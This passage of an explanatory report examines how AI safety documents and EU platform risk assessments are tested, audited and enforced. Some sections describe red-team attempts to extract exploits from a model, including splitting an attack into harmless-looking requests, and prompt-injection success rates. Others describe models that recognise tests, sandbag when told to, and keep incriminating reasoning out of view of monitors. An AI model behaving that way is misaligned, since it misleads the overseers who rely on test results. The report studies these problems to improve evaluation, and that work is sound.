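The rule follows from a short calculation. If a safeguard fails with probability p each time, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

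| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 24 | about 12% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

The first two rows match tests of Fable 5.1 by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 24 scenarios and got no useful information from 100 harmful queries. These are good results, but if the queries were independent, a safeguard that failed on 3% of such queries would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

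It can be hard to count independent trials. Another company, Trajectory Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and never obtained a complete exploit from that model alone. The number of separate tasks would be a better n for the rule of three than the number of requests, because the testers sent many requests for the same task and adjusted them as they went. Using 6,500 would give an upper bound of about 0.05%, but the rule assumes independent trials.

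It can also be hard to say what counts as a failure. In four sessions, the Trajectory Labs testers built a working exploit by getting harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 and completing the attack with a weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, Fable's safeguards made little difference in these sessions, but a stricter reader could still count four failures instead of none.

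The rule's biggest limitation is that the trials must resemble real use. Gray Swan's result applies to queries and attacks like the ones it tried. If criminals discover a trick that none of the trials included, the safeguard could fail every time they use it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, warns that fixed tests can miss unforeseen harms and that skilled attackers can get around them. It recommends adding red-teaming, where people look for ways to cause harm with a model, and continued monitoring after release.

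Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's limitations to explain that, for its tests of the model's behaviour, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Some of the card's other tests probably produce higher failure rates than ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built them from cases that its existing models handled badly.

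A low failure rate may also be too high if attackers can keep trying. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page), up from 96.23%. Failures therefore fell from 377 to 21 per 10,000. But if each attempt were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For another set of attacks, OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt in a series, which is a better measure of protection against a persistent attacker.

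### How hard the testers tried

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't draw the ability out. Drawing it out, called elicitation, can include better prompts, extra training, tool access, more time and removing the model's tendency to refuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that current assessments may not bring out a system's full capabilities.

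Several small shortcuts in testing can combine to produce a large underestimate. Suppose testers use an older model, give it no tools and allow it little time to reason, and each choice halves the measured score. The test would show only an eighth of what the best available system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which looks at academic studies of AI, works through a similar example for a programming test and arrives at about 12%. That figure is only an illustration, because it uses some interpolated values and treats the losses as independent.

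Refusals are a particular problem in tests about weapons, because a model that declines to answer looks incapable. For much of its biological testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version refused or did worse than it could on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

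Readers also need to know whether the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this because it listed prompt engineering, extra training and tools as elicitation methods but didn't explain why they would match the efforts of the attackers it was worried about. Those efforts could range from an amateur trying a few prompts to a government laboratory spending months adapting a model.

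Even with strong elicitation, a score means little without a human comparison. Reed and colleagues showed with Gemini 2.5 Pro that comparing a model only with its predecessors can hide that it already beats experts. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives a human comparison for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. For a test of designing RNA sequences, the card compares the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

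Expert opinion is harder to compare. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical or biological attack, on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (as much as a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on who they are and how well they use the model. It helps that Anthropic published the individual ratings, because an average would have hidden the disagreement.

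### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell or guess that they are being tested. If a model behaves better because of this, the results will make it look safer than it is in use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Test recognition is no longer a rare problem. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview reported internal signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed some of these cases, because the signs could be present even when the model wrote nothing about being tested.

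A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for when a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for when the model then acts on this in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A clean record from monitoring a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. These findings don't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

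Developers could help readers by reporting results separately for conversations with and without signs that the model recognised the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, a rate of 1%. If it showed signs of recognising the test in 290 of them and misbehaved in none of those, its rate in the other 710 is 1.4%. The true difference could be larger, since the methods for detecting recognition will miss some cases.

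More realistic tests should also help, but a model can mistake a real situation for a test, as in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

### A standard for reporting tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist that they developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Reed and colleagues later used it to grade three model reports. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automatic grader.

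No one seems to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 system card, but the virology test in Anthropic's September card gives some idea of how a current one compares.

| STREAM group | What it asks | What the card gives for the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns and what result would be worrying | Help for people with basic training to make known weapons; a score at or above the expert average |
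| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions and how graders scored them | Multiple-choice questions with images, with details in earlier cards |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards and methods used | A note that several scores on this group of tests come from an earlier version without safeguards |
| Performance | The typical score and its uncertainty | 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval |
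| Baseline | How well people did and who they were | An expert average of 0.221 |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and what would have proved it wrong | The model "may cross" the threshold, judging from this and other tests |

This is better than the spring 2025 reports in some respects. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its version of the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. According to Reed and colleagues, no test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than five criteria even in part, and the highest counts for o3 and Claude Opus 4 were 11 each.

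Anthropic also disclosed that it had changed how it ran the virology test, and gave scores from both versions for two older models. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Without this information, a reader might have mistaken a gap of a few hundredths for a real difference in ability.

The virology score had little effect on what Anthropic did, because the company already treats its strongest models as able to help novices with known weapons and applies matching safeguards. The more important question was whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could not, partly because experts found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. STREAM covers neither that kind of expert red-teaming nor experiments that measure how much a model helps people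 with a task.

Like other checklists, STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, as McCaslin and colleagues stress. Because it is about dangerous capabilities, it doesn't cover how to report a filter's misses and false alarms.

Developers could reasonably object to some of the criteria on grounds of secrecy, since a sample question about weapons might help an attacker. STREAM proposes that the developer leave out the sensitive details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Publishing even one example from a private test, with parts blacked out if necessary, would help. Claude Opus 4's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan.

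Most published AI test results lack much more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* examined over 100,000 results, most of them unrelated to weapons, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one setting that others would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both published a result, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had published a result, so readers had no other result to compare it with. Where several organisations had published results for the same measure, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

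## Who checks the documents: hired auditors and outside evaluators

Readers of a risk assessment or system card rarely have the data to check it, so they rely on someone with better access to do so. The DSA gives that job to an auditor whom the platform hires and pays. In the first round, auditors caught many factual mistakes, but on systemic risk most of them checked only that the company had followed and documented a process. AI developers face no comparable yearly audit. They more often let outsiders test the model itself, which can reveal more about a safeguard, but the developer usually chooses the tester and strongly influences what the public learns.

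### How a DSA audit works

The company chooses an auditor and signs a written agreement with it on the scope, access and timetable. The auditor attaches this agreement to the final report. The company then gives the auditor details of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The law also entitles the auditor to access data, documents, computer systems, test environments and premises, and to speak to staff (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

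Most auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard from accounting for checking things other than past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's main techniques. Auditors question managers, watch staff carry out a procedure, repeat procedures themselves, ask third parties for confirmation, and inspect records, settings or samples of code.

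These techniques suit simple duties, such as a platform's duty to confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content. The accounting firm EY inspected a report submitted on Facebook and saw that the confirmation went out automatically and without delay. But no single inspection can show whether a recommender system harms teenagers.

The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for each opinion, meaning a high but not absolute level of certainty. Under the weaker "limited assurance" standard, an auditor only has to report that it found no sign of a serious error.

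Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited ten services, Deloitte four and KPMG three. (Zornetta counts nine for EY, but the services listed add up to ten.) X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. Neither audit used ISAE 3000, which makes them harder to compare with the rest.

### Failing overall but passing on risk

Auditors gave every service except Wikipedia a negative overall opinion in the first round, according to *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024). Yet they also found that companies met more than 85% of the requirements on average.

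Both results follow from the audit rule that a negative opinion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor examines 75 duties and a company has an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, the company has only about a 22% chance (0.98^75) of passing overall. X failed even though it complied with 72 of the 83 duties in Zornetta's count. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how a service manages any particular risk.

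The opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were much more favorable. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audits and found that most opinions on these articles were "positive" or "positive with comments". Only X received negative opinions. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers of opinion because the Commission was investigating those services.

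Zornetta's survey is the fullest academic count of the opinions, but its totals are approximate. They include no "not compliant" findings for ten of the services that Scott reports as failing overall. Disclaimers may explain some of these cases, and the category "partly compliant" probably includes some duties that auditors had marked as failed. The survey's tables also contain errors. One lists no failed duties for Zalando, while another records that it failed the duty to publish accurate transparency reports.

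### What the auditors examined

Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a formal process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a safeguard, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, all recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. But none of them named a feature that should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

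EY's audit of YouTube shows the limits of this approach. EY wrote that it inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each probability and severity score. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, could not tell whether EY had questioned any of them or formed its own view of YouTube's risks. An auditor who doesn't question the scores can confirm that a company multiplied 4 by 3 and recorded why it chose the 3, even if the right score was 5.

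The company often supplies the standard as well. In its agreement with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Its audit criteria for Facebook were the text of the DSA and, where available, "management's definition" of unclear words. Facebook had to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which it defined as within 72 hours. It also had to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven or more violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance where EY told Meta that a definition was too weak.

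Publishing these definitions is still useful because outsiders can argue about whether seven violations is too many. But if the auditor accepts Facebook's reading of the law, the audit measures only whether the company keeps its own promises.

The auditors also said little about algorithms. EY wrote in its YouTube audit that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. Recommender systems are one of the main things a platform must consider under Article 34, so the audits leave out much of what a reader would want checked.

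The Commission's audit rules seem to require more. Auditors must analyse whether the company assessed its risks diligently and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". If they have reasonable doubts, they must run tests, including on algorithms. Holznagel accepts that the rules are ambiguous, because most of their detail concerns how the company carried out its assessment. Even so, the word "effective" suggests that auditors should measure the safeguards' effects.

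In fairness to the auditors, large audit firms objected during the Commission's 2023 consultation on the rules that they would have to set the criteria themselves and that the audits would be hard to compare. The Commission chose flexible rules anyway, so auditors had to give a firm opinion on whether a company had properly assessed, say, its effect on civic discourse, with no agreed measure of that effect.

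Auditors did better where they had something definite to compare. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones Zalando had published. Deloitte also found mistakes in Booking.com's count of government orders about illegal products. EY found that Meta had left out required figures on monetisation restrictions. Content moderation duties leave records that an auditor can count, and according to KPMG they attracted the most negative opinions in the second round, especially the duties on complaints, trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports get priority) and repeated misuse.

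### FTI's audit of X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how the company handled systemic risk. FTI began its audit in March 2024 and gave opinions even on the duties under investigation.

In its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI Consulting accepted that X had carried out a risk assessment, though late, but gave a negative opinion on Article 34(2), the duty to examine how the platform's own systems and practices affect the risks. FTI saw no evidence that X had done this in a "robust and effective way". X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but it did not provide the assessment.

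FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves some posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI wanted X to consider the policy a possible source of risk too, because harmful posts stay on the site.

The second negative opinion, on Article 35, was about whether X had evidence that its safeguards worked. X judged them by how much harmful content users reported after its systems had missed it. FTI found no other measure of effectiveness and concluded that X could not confirm that its safeguards were reducing risk as intended. FTI recommended that X define an objective for each safeguard, choose indicators, collect data and test the results. A platform that did this would have much of what the reviewers found missing from the published risk assessments.

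X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It had already fixed some smaller problems, such as a faulty link to a contact form. On the two negative opinions about systemic risk, it wrote that it "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations" and would await the Commission's decision, and it entered "Not applicable" in the space for describing what it had done instead. It said the law was unclear and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's decision.

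X's reason may have justified delaying an expensive redesign, but it was a weak excuse for not measuring whether safeguards work, because the Commission was unlikely to object to the measurement.

### The change of auditor

For the second round, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Albert notes that, of the 19 services that had by then published two rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) gives no opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the two on which FTI had based its negative opinions about systemic risk.

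| Duty | FTI's opinion, 2024 | X's reply | BDO's opinion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments; the first assessment was late | The next one was on time | None |
| Examine design and other factors, Article 34(2) | Negative | Will await the Commission's decision | None |
| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Keeps assessments in a dedicated folder | Positive or positive with comments |
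| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | Will await the Commission's decision | None |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | Negative | Existing measures are appropriate | Positive or positive with comments |

The last row matters as much as the missing opinions. FTI failed X on protecting minors because X mostly relied on users to state their own age. X refused to add stronger age checks, but BDO passed X the following year. X may have improved in other ways, and the Commission's guidelines on minors came out just after BDO's audit period ended. But BDO's terms also made X responsible for interpreting the law and setting benchmarks, so the two auditors may have applied different standards.

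BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion, but only because it could not test the ten provisions. It wrote that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Someone who compared only the overall opinions would miss that FTI had found failures while BDO reported none.

Albert thinks X switched to an auditor it could expect to withhold opinions. The timing is consistent with this, but X may have had other reasons, such as cost, and changing auditors regularly can be good practice. The DSA allows a company to change auditors after an unfavourable audit without giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

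FTI was sometimes more lenient than the European Commission. It found that X complied with the duty to keep a public, searchable repository of its advertisements, though it suggested improvements. The European Commission (2026) later fined X partly over this repository, relying on much more revealing tests. Researchers took a random sample of 250 advertisements shown to French users and could find only 58% of them in the repository. The Commission's own technical analysis showed that every search took at least three minutes and 20 seconds, because the tool sent 100 status requests two seconds apart before it produced a report. When testers sent the requests faster, they got the same report within seconds.

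X cited FTI's favourable opinion in its defence. An audit that misses a problem can therefore be worse than no audit, because the company can use it to argue against the regulator.

The European Commission has since put X under a stricter kind of audit. Under an action plan that the Commission accepted in 2026, an outside auditor will check the changes X has promised, and X must fully implement any recommendations. The board of national regulators still considered the plan's audit measures insufficient.

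### Why auditors stay silent during investigations

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advised auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit for this reason, and KPMG left six out of its TikTok audit.

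The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. BDO added that it didn't have enough documents explaining why the Commission had opened its proceedings or what criteria it was using. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because of an investigation. The company could redact any confidential information from the public version. A refusal to cooperate might give the auditor grounds to stop, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors did not rely on it.

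Holznagel's argument is stronger. Every auditor works with incomplete evidence, and an opinion only has to rest on what the auditor could obtain. FTI dealt with the problem by writing that its audit did not prejudge any decision by the authorities. The X advertisement case shows that the fear of contradiction is realistic, but it also suggests that FTI needed to test more. Holznagel argues that an investigation should give an auditor reasonable doubt, which triggers extra tests under the audit rules.

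The practice also means that the more seriously the Commission suspects a platform, the less the public learns from its audit. This could continue for years if the company appeals. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed whether these disclaimers were legal.

FTI's audits of Pornhub show that an auditor can judge the substance of a platform's arguments. Although the Commission had opened proceedings against the site over the protection of minors in May 2025, FTI rejected its case against age verification and, as Scott and Jahangir report, rated it non-compliant on that duty in 2026 for the second year in a row. Pornhub did not change its position. An auditor can publish a clear finding, but only a regulator or court can make the company act on it.

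### When auditors test the same duty differently

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They studied duties that depend on algorithms but have more specific requirements than the systemic risk duties: a ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data (Article 26), users' control over recommendations (Articles 27 and 38), and a ban on profiling minors for advertising (Article 28). They did not study the audit opinions on systemic risk.

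Methods varied even within one firm. A platform must not show advertisements based on profiling to users it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated how the service sorts minors from adults, using several sources of data, but gave no error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted a definition of reasonable certainty that relied on the age the user had entered. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult under that definition.

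The tests of recommendation controls differed too. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it reported only that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG said it could not determine whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the year, because it had too little evidence to assess all the changes to TikTok's recommender systems.

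Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok did worse where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms were given passing results on claims with little published support. With only four audits, this could be a coincidence. But if the pattern is general, auditors are rewarded for sounding confident.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a separate comparison of eight platforms, supports the same conclusion. Auditors judged all eight compliant with the rule on disclosing influencers' advertisements, although they interpreted the rule differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

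Solarova and colleagues could see only the public versions of the audit reports, not the confidential annexes, where the auditors may have described stronger tests. They also had to rely on the auditors' own accounts of their work.

### Simulated users as a better test

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users. To check the ban on profiling minors, an auditor would create accounts for one group of simulated users aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, such as gaming or fitness. The simulated users would search for and watch videos about these interests, then use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. Software would count how many advertisements matched their interests. If the minors did not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling the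 minors.

This would measure what the platform does, but the proposed comparison needs work because its result depends on the sample size. Suppose each group sees 100 advertisements, and 40 of those shown to adults match their interests, compared with 30 of those shown to minors. The difference is not statistically significant, so the platform fails. If each group sees 1,000 advertisements and the proportions stay the same, the difference is highly significant, so the platform passes even though its behavior is identical.

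A better control would be a group of minors' accounts with different interests. If the young gamers see gaming advertisements and the young fitness fans don't, that is much stronger evidence of profiling, whatever adults see. The auditor would still have to rule out advertisements chosen to match the video on the screen, which doesn't require a profile.

An auditor could use similar accounts to measure how often a recommender shows self-harm videos to simulated 14-year-olds, then compare the result with the probability score in the company's systemic risk assessment. The auditor could then identify a daily event that the company had scored as "unlikely" without having to decide how much harm is acceptable.

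Simulated users can't show how a real child feels after watching a video, or whether managers ignored a warning. Solarova and colleagues also admit that current tests with simulated users are artificial, hard to repeat and costly to adapt to each platform. They want these tests to supplement ordinary audits, not replace them.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complementary method in which auditors sample content and analyse it against the law. They can sample before moderation to learn what people are trying to post, and afterwards to learn what users can still see. Auditors are well placed to do this because outside researchers usually can't get posts that a platform has removed.

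### Who reviews AI developers' documents

Much of the outside checking in AI already involves testing. For example, the security companies Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs tried to get past Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards. Few DSA auditors seem to have done anything comparable. But these testers addressed only a narrow question about hacking, and Anthropic reported their results in its own system card. They did not assess whether the rest of the card was accurate or whether the release was wise.

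A review of the developer's reasoning comes closer to an audit. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, together with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Such a reviewer can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but often has to rely on the developer for that evidence.

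Anthropic built on this in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in February 2026. It promised regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, a public review by outside experts who would see a full or nearly full copy of the report. This goes further than most DSA audits because the reviewers would judge the reasoning as well as the process. But Anthropic selects the reviewers and can change the policy.

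Government institutes are less dependent on the companies. In November 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get around the built-in safeguards they tested in most cases. More recently, UK government testers reported an incident separate from the four break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 report. These institutes can recruit specialists in subjects such as biological weapons, in which few private auditors have expertise. But their early access to models has largely depended on agreements with the developers.

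The EU Code of Practice makes outside evaluation a more regular requirement. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks unless the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip the testing if they looked early enough and found no suitable evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

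The second exception is understandable in a field with few specialists, but it could make outside evaluation easy to avoid. A developer that offers a short deadline or poor access may find that nobody suitable applies. A DSA platform has no such exception and must find an auditor every year.

The Code also protects evaluators who study a model after its release. Developers must give some of them free access, may not retaliate against them for publishing, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. The evaluators must meet conditions such as disclosing security flaws responsibly. FTI did not need a similar right because the DSA required X to publish FTI's criticism.

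| Reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the question | Access | Whether disagreement reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA auditor | The platform | The law, often with the platform's own benchmarks | Data, systems, premises and staff | Yes, in the published audit, minus confidential parts |
| Company testing a developer's safeguards | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | Depends on the contract and on what the developer reports |
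| METR, reviewing Anthropic's 2025 report | METR says it takes no payment from developers for evaluations | Anthropic's claims about its own risks | The report and further information from Anthropic | Yes, METR published its review |
| Government institute | The state | The institute, often in agreement with the developer | The model before release, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the institute chooses to publish |
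| Evaluator required by the Code before release | Usually the developer | The risks the Code covers | Enough to test the model properly | The AI Office gets any available report; the public may get only a summary |

DSA auditors have the broadest access, and their reports are the most likely to be published, but most auditors have used these advantages cautiously. AI evaluators tend to ask harder questions about a smaller part of the company. California's SB 53 does little to give them the same advantages, since it does not require developers to publish outside evaluators' full reports.

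Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would place evaluators inside the leading labs. Someone inside a lab could see things that a test of the finished model misses, such as how staff use an unreleased model or, as in David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI, whether a launch date left time to act on a warning.

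David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Suspicion is reasonable when a company helps design its own supervision, but it is a reason to look closely at the terms of the evaluators' work. If the lab could choose and dismiss them, it could do what X did after FTI's audit. A public body could appoint and pay them instead, and the law could let them publish their disagreements after removing dangerous details.

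## What regulators did about weak risk assessments

By early December 2026 the European Commission had fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for assessing their systemic risks badly. It had also told TikTok and Meta that it thought their assessments were inadequate. In most of these cases it tested the service or gathered outside evidence, then compared its findings with the company's assessment. No regulator appears to have punished an AI developer for a weak safety document, and American law makes it difficult to do so.

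### How a case proceeds

A case begins when the Commission opens formal proceedings, which means only that it is investigating. If it then thinks the company broke the law, it sends preliminary findings. The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the board of national regulators. The Commission may accept binding promises from the company or issue a final decision with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

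After a final decision on risk assessment, the company must submit an action plan. The board has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide. A company that still doesn't comply may have to make periodic penalty payments.

| Company and subject | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 | 28 May 2026, €200 million |
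| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026, €550 million |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | None yet |
| TikTok, repeated harmful recommendations | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | None yet |
| Meta, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 2026 | None yet |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | None yet |
| X, the Grok chatbot | January 2026 | None yet | None yet |

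The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for transparency breaches and not for a poor risk assessment.

### Temu: an assessment that could have described any marketplace

The Temu decision was about the assessment alone. The Commission did not have to show that Temu's safeguards had failed, only that the company had not studied its risks diligently. It described this as "a particularly serious infringement" in the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), which lists three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment:

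- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its recommender systems, or the influencers who promote its products, could spread them.

The Commission had an independent organisation buy goods on Temu and test them to check how often customers might encounter illegal products. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data consistent with these results.

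The Commission gave no exact percentages. The testers may also have picked chargers and toys because these are often dangerous, so their results can't be applied to everything Temu sells. But Temu could have run the same kind of test on a random sample of its products, which would have been a far better basis for a probability score than industry-wide figures.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it was reviewing its options, according to Moedani's *EU Fines Temu €200 Million for Failing to Protect Consumers* (2026). It later said it had changed its approach since its DSA duties began in 2024. That is plausible because Temu made the assessment in October 2024, just after those duties began.

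The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026. The plan has five parts, as described in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu will:

- analyse the risks of its own platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal products;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommender systems make the problem worse;
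- study how sellers deliberately use its features to promote illegal goods.

Temu must also write an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times, it has four months to do so, but EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports that the four months are for carrying out the whole plan. Either way, the deadline is in late February 2027, more than two years after the faulty assessment.

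Much will depend on which metrics Temu chooses. If an outside tester bought chargers and toys every six months by the same method, the results would show whether the share of dangerous ones was falling, which a count of deleted listings would not show.

In a second case, on Temu's safeguards, the European Commission has provisionally found that the company's product checks and system of sanctions were ineffective and its content moderation was weak (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 17 November 2026).

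### AliExpress: one measure that missed the problem

The AliExpress fine is the largest under the DSA so far. It covers both the assessment and the safeguards, which may partly explain why it is much larger than Temu's. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* explains the Commission's reasons in detail.

AliExpress overestimated how well its system found and removed illegal products, so it did not realistically compare the number of human moderators with their workload. It also did not properly assess how its recommendations and advertising spread illegal products. In tests, the Commission's staff found many such products that AliExpress had recommended or advertised to customers before removing them.

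The Commission's remaining criticism was that AliExpress "lacked quantitative metrics in its assessment", as datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* quotes it. The company had used a single indicator, which did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or from reappearing in a similar form.

A single indicator can mislead in this way. Suppose a marketplace measures only the share of reported listings that it deletes. Customers report 1,000 illegal listings and the marketplace deletes 950, so it scores 95%. If the sellers then relist 800 of the deleted products under slightly different titles, the score stays at 95% even though customers can still buy 850 of the original 1,000 products.

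The Commission found similar gaps between AliExpress's rules and what happened on the site. Some illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them. Shops remained active after AliExpress sanctioned them, and sellers avoided product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. A risk assessment that only described the rules would have missed these problems.

AliExpress called the fine "disproportionate" and told the Associated Press that it did not reflect the company's "significant, proactive enhancements" (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company said it was considering its options, though it reportedly planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). The Commission had already counted the DSA's newness in the company's favour when it set the amount. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit an action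 plan, so the Commission might not decide on it until about 20 December.

### TikTok: harm from videos that break no rule

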